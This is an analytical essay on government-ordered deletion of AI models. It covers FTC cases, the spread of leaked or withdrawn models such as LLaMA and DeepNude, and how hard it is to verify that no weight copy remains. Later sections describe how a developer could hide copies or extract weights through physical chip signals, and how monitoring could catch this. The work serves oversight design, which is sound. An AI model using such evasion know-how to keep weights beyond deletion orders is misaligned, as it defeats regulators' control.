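Everalbum ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop face recognition, in some cases without users' clear consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to destroy any models built even partly with users' facial data, along with the numerical descriptions of faces for which users had not given consent.

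The order came too late to cause any delay. The company, now called Paravision, told Biometric Update that it had released a replacement without Ever users' data in September 2020 (*FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*). That was four months before the FTC announced the settlement and eight before the order became final. In its compliance report, Paravision says it trained the technology it sells on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. If the technology ranks among the best in the world, as Paravision also says, losing the users' photos did little lasting harm to its capability.

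Under the Everalbum order, the company had to get users' express consent before training on their facial data again, but it could train on any other data it lawfully held. That restriction suits a privacy violation, but to contain a dangerous capability, a government would have to ban any new model with that capability, whatever data the developer used.

In 2022 the FTC used the remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW had to delete the data unless parents later consented, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million (FTC, 2022). The agency never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), so WW may have had no model to destroy.

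Similar orders followed against the doorbell company Ring and the education company Edmodo, according to Locke Lord (2024), but the FTC now seems less willing to use them. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deletion as one of the "more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. He spoke on March 30, 2026, the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment.

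In 2014, OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, to train face recognition. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that, after Democrats criticized the settlement, Clarifai told the FTC it had deleted three million photos and told a congresswoman's office it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company didn't say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had received the photos twelve years earlier, so it had ample time to profit from those models and replace them.

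### How the FTC checks compliance

The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements to verify that companies have deleted their models. Everalbum and WW each had to confirm under penalty of perjury that they had destroyed theirs. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes this requirement from the Kurbo settlement. In its compliance report a year after its order, Paravision wrote only one sentence about deletion, stating that it had submitted the required statements on time.

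The FTC can investigate if it doubts a statement. For 20 years under the Everalbum order, it can demand records within ten days, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers. The Cambridge Analytica order went further by requiring access to the company's computers and passwords, but none of these powers is a technical test of whether a model has been deleted.

In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies can't see inside companies' systems well enough to gather evidence that would hold up at trial. They want companies to document how their policies become code, and they want a public board that can produce forensic evidence. Such records could help an investigator establish which models a company trained on which data. A sworn statement gives less assurance, although an executive who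 signs a false one risks prosecution and exposure by a former employee.

### Why punish a company by deleting a common model

Deletion can still be a useful penalty when many other companies offer the same capability, because it prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. Before Everalbum, the FTC had let Google and Facebook keep face recognition technology they improved with illegally obtained data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the new approach "an important course correction", according to Biometric Update.

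*Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues that deleting only the data leaves the company with the benefit of using it, because the model has already learned from it. A company will then take data without permission whenever the expected penalty is lower than the price of a license. Suppose a license costs $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%. If the penalty is losing the data after training, it costs the company almost nothing. If the penalty is losing a model worth $60 million, the expected loss is $12 million, so buying the license is cheaper.

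That calculation depends on retraining time. If the company could quickly rebuild the model for $15 million, including the license, its expected loss would be only $3 million, and taking the data would be profitable. LexBlog raises this problem with the Everalbum order, noting that larger companies could collect new data and rebuild their models in days or weeks. Rivals' models make the penalty harsher, because customers can switch to them while the company retrains.

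*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that the threat of losing a vital business asset changes companies' incentives far more than a small fine does. This matters particularly for the FTC, which usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception. But three of its deletion orders are weak evidence that the threat works, because Cambridge Analytica had closed, Everalbum already had a replacement and Kurbo may have had no model to lose. Cohen and colleagues say the FTC's settlements in general have failed to discourage later violations, but they mostly criticize settlements that require privacy programs and audits, which cost a company much less than losing its main product.

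### Models that are already public

*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had already released openly. The company could destroy its own files and truthfully swear to it while thousands of other people kept their copies. Three earlier withdrawals by developers, none under a deletion order, show what tends to happen.

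DeepNude was an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator took it offline in late June 2019, a day after the news site Motherboard reported on it. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing sites, Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub, which then removed some of them. The method was also easy to copy, because the creator had adapted pix2pix, published software that converts one kind of picture into another.

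The withdrawal made DeepNude somewhat harder to get, because the official download was gone and some files that claimed to be the app contained malware. But by 2020, users could get fake nudes just by sending a photo to a service on Telegram. The security company Sensity, which believed the service used a version of DeepNude, found that people had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women through it and related channels. In 2026 the FTC was preparing warning letters to "nudify" platforms that appeared to lack the process a new law required for removing such images at victims' request. Officials can enforce that requirement against a platform without finding every copy of the model.

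Meta meant to share the weights of its LLaMA models only with approved researchers. In early March 2023, a week after Meta announced the models, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, but people kept sharing the files directly with each other. By March 10, free software called llama.cpp could run the smaller models on a laptop.

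LLaMA's license still deterred companies, because it forbade commercial use and a business can't easily hide which model its product relies on. That restriction gave other developers a reason to replicate the model. By June, OpenLLaMA, an imitation trained from scratch, was available for commercial use, and in July Meta released Llama 2 on terms that allowed most businesses to use it. Hobbyists got LLaMA almost immediately through the leak, while law-abiding companies waited about four months for a comparable model.

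Two companies have tried to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Runway published the weights in October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove them but soon dropped the request. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in the dataset behind the model. It recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway removed its main copy from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without explaining why.

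Other users put copies of the model on the same site within days. Programs that fetched it from Runway's address stopped working until someone updated the address, but people who already had the files were unaffected. Runway had little legal power to stop the copying because the model's license gave users irrevocable permission to share it. Meta could at least argue that copies of LLaMA infringed its rights.

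There are no good counts of users before and after these withdrawals, so it is hard to say how much casual use they prevented. The effect was probably largest for DeepNude, at least at first, because many of its users wanted a finished app and may not have known how to install a copy. It was probably smallest for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people had already been downloading it for almost two years and a replacement appeared on the same site. A host that also removed the replacements could keep casual users away for longer.

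### Proving that no copy remains

A closed model is easier to delete than one with published weights, but Barnett calls proving that it has been deleted an unsolved problem, partly because training leaves copies on many chips and in regularly saved versions. Each version saved late in training may be nearly as dangerous as the final one.

Small doubts about each copy add up. If an inspector is 99% sure that each of ten copies is gone, and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are gone is about 90%. With 100 copies, it falls to 37%.

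A copy would also be easy to hide, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. The 16,000 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B together have about 1,280 terabytes of memory, so an inspector who confirmed that 99.9% of it was empty could still have missed a complete model. A copy could also be on the data center's disks or in an employee's home.

Tamper-proof records of every copy would help, but Barnett points out that someone might extract the weights without leaving an entry, for example by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer would find this much easier than an outside thief, and also has a motive to cheat, since a model worth banning is likely to be valuable.

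Computer scientists can prove that a single device has been erased. In a method that Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small devices, an inspector fills the entire memory with random data and then has the device send it back. Without outside help, the device can return all the data only by overwriting whatever was there before. The method requires a known device of known size, so it can't rule out a copy on a drive the inspector doesn't know about, which is the main difficulty with AI models.

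Recent research concentrates on checking what chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines methods such as re-running part of a chip's recorded work to see whether the results match, and measuring chips' physical signals to account for their computing. These methods could help show that monitored chips weren't running the deleted model, even if a copy still existed somewhere. But a copy needs only a few chips to run, so inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large data centers. This is partly why Barnett wants any halt to come before training.

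Another approach is to remove only the model's dangerous knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that current techniques for this "unlearning" are insufficient, but it rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that usable techniques might be one to five years away. Unlearning may never work for advanced models if the dangerous knowledge overlaps too much with useful knowledge. A user who could retrain the model might restore the removed knowledge.

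How much proof of deletion a government needs depends on what it fears. For a privacy violation, a sworn statement may be enough, because one forgotten backup does limited harm and the company has a lot to lose by lying. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, a single surviving copy could defeat the purpose of the order. Rival states would also have little reason to trust each other's sworn statements.

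### When to order deletion

Deletion works best on a model that has just finished training and has not been released. At that point most of the replication lag remains, rivals have not collected any of the model's answers to train on, and only the developer's own staff have had access to the weights. Barnett thinks authorities might also be able to stop the spread if the weights had reached only a limited group, though it would be extremely difficult to prove that nobody had copied them further.

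Even then, a government should combine the order with a limit on retraining. Suppose open-weight models trail a new model by four to seven months, the lag AISI measured for hacking, and the developer needs three months to retrain the deleted model. Deletion alone would keep the model's capabilities out of downloadable form for at most four to seven months, but the developer could have its own copy back after three. A one-to-four-month ban on retraining would close that gap. If a closed rival was only two months behind, the ban would add nothing unless it also covered the rival.

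The ban would need a clear test, such as a maximum score on a set of hacking tasks. Otherwise, the developer could train a slightly different model with the same ability. The ban would also have to cover the engineers who know how to build the model, because they could shorten the lag that the order relies on if they joined a rival during the ban.

Unlike a recall, deletion also destroys evidence for investigators, a tool that defenders might need and a model that safety researchers could study. The FTC's orders address part of this problem by letting companies keep material that a court or another agency requires. A government that isn't sure how dangerous a model is can start with a recall, have inspectors count and lock away the copies, and order deletion later. Waiting makes sense only while the copies are secure. If a foreign intelligence service had a 10% chance of stealing the weights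 in a year, keeping them for six months would carry a risk of about 5%. That might be acceptable for a model that rivals will soon match, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe.
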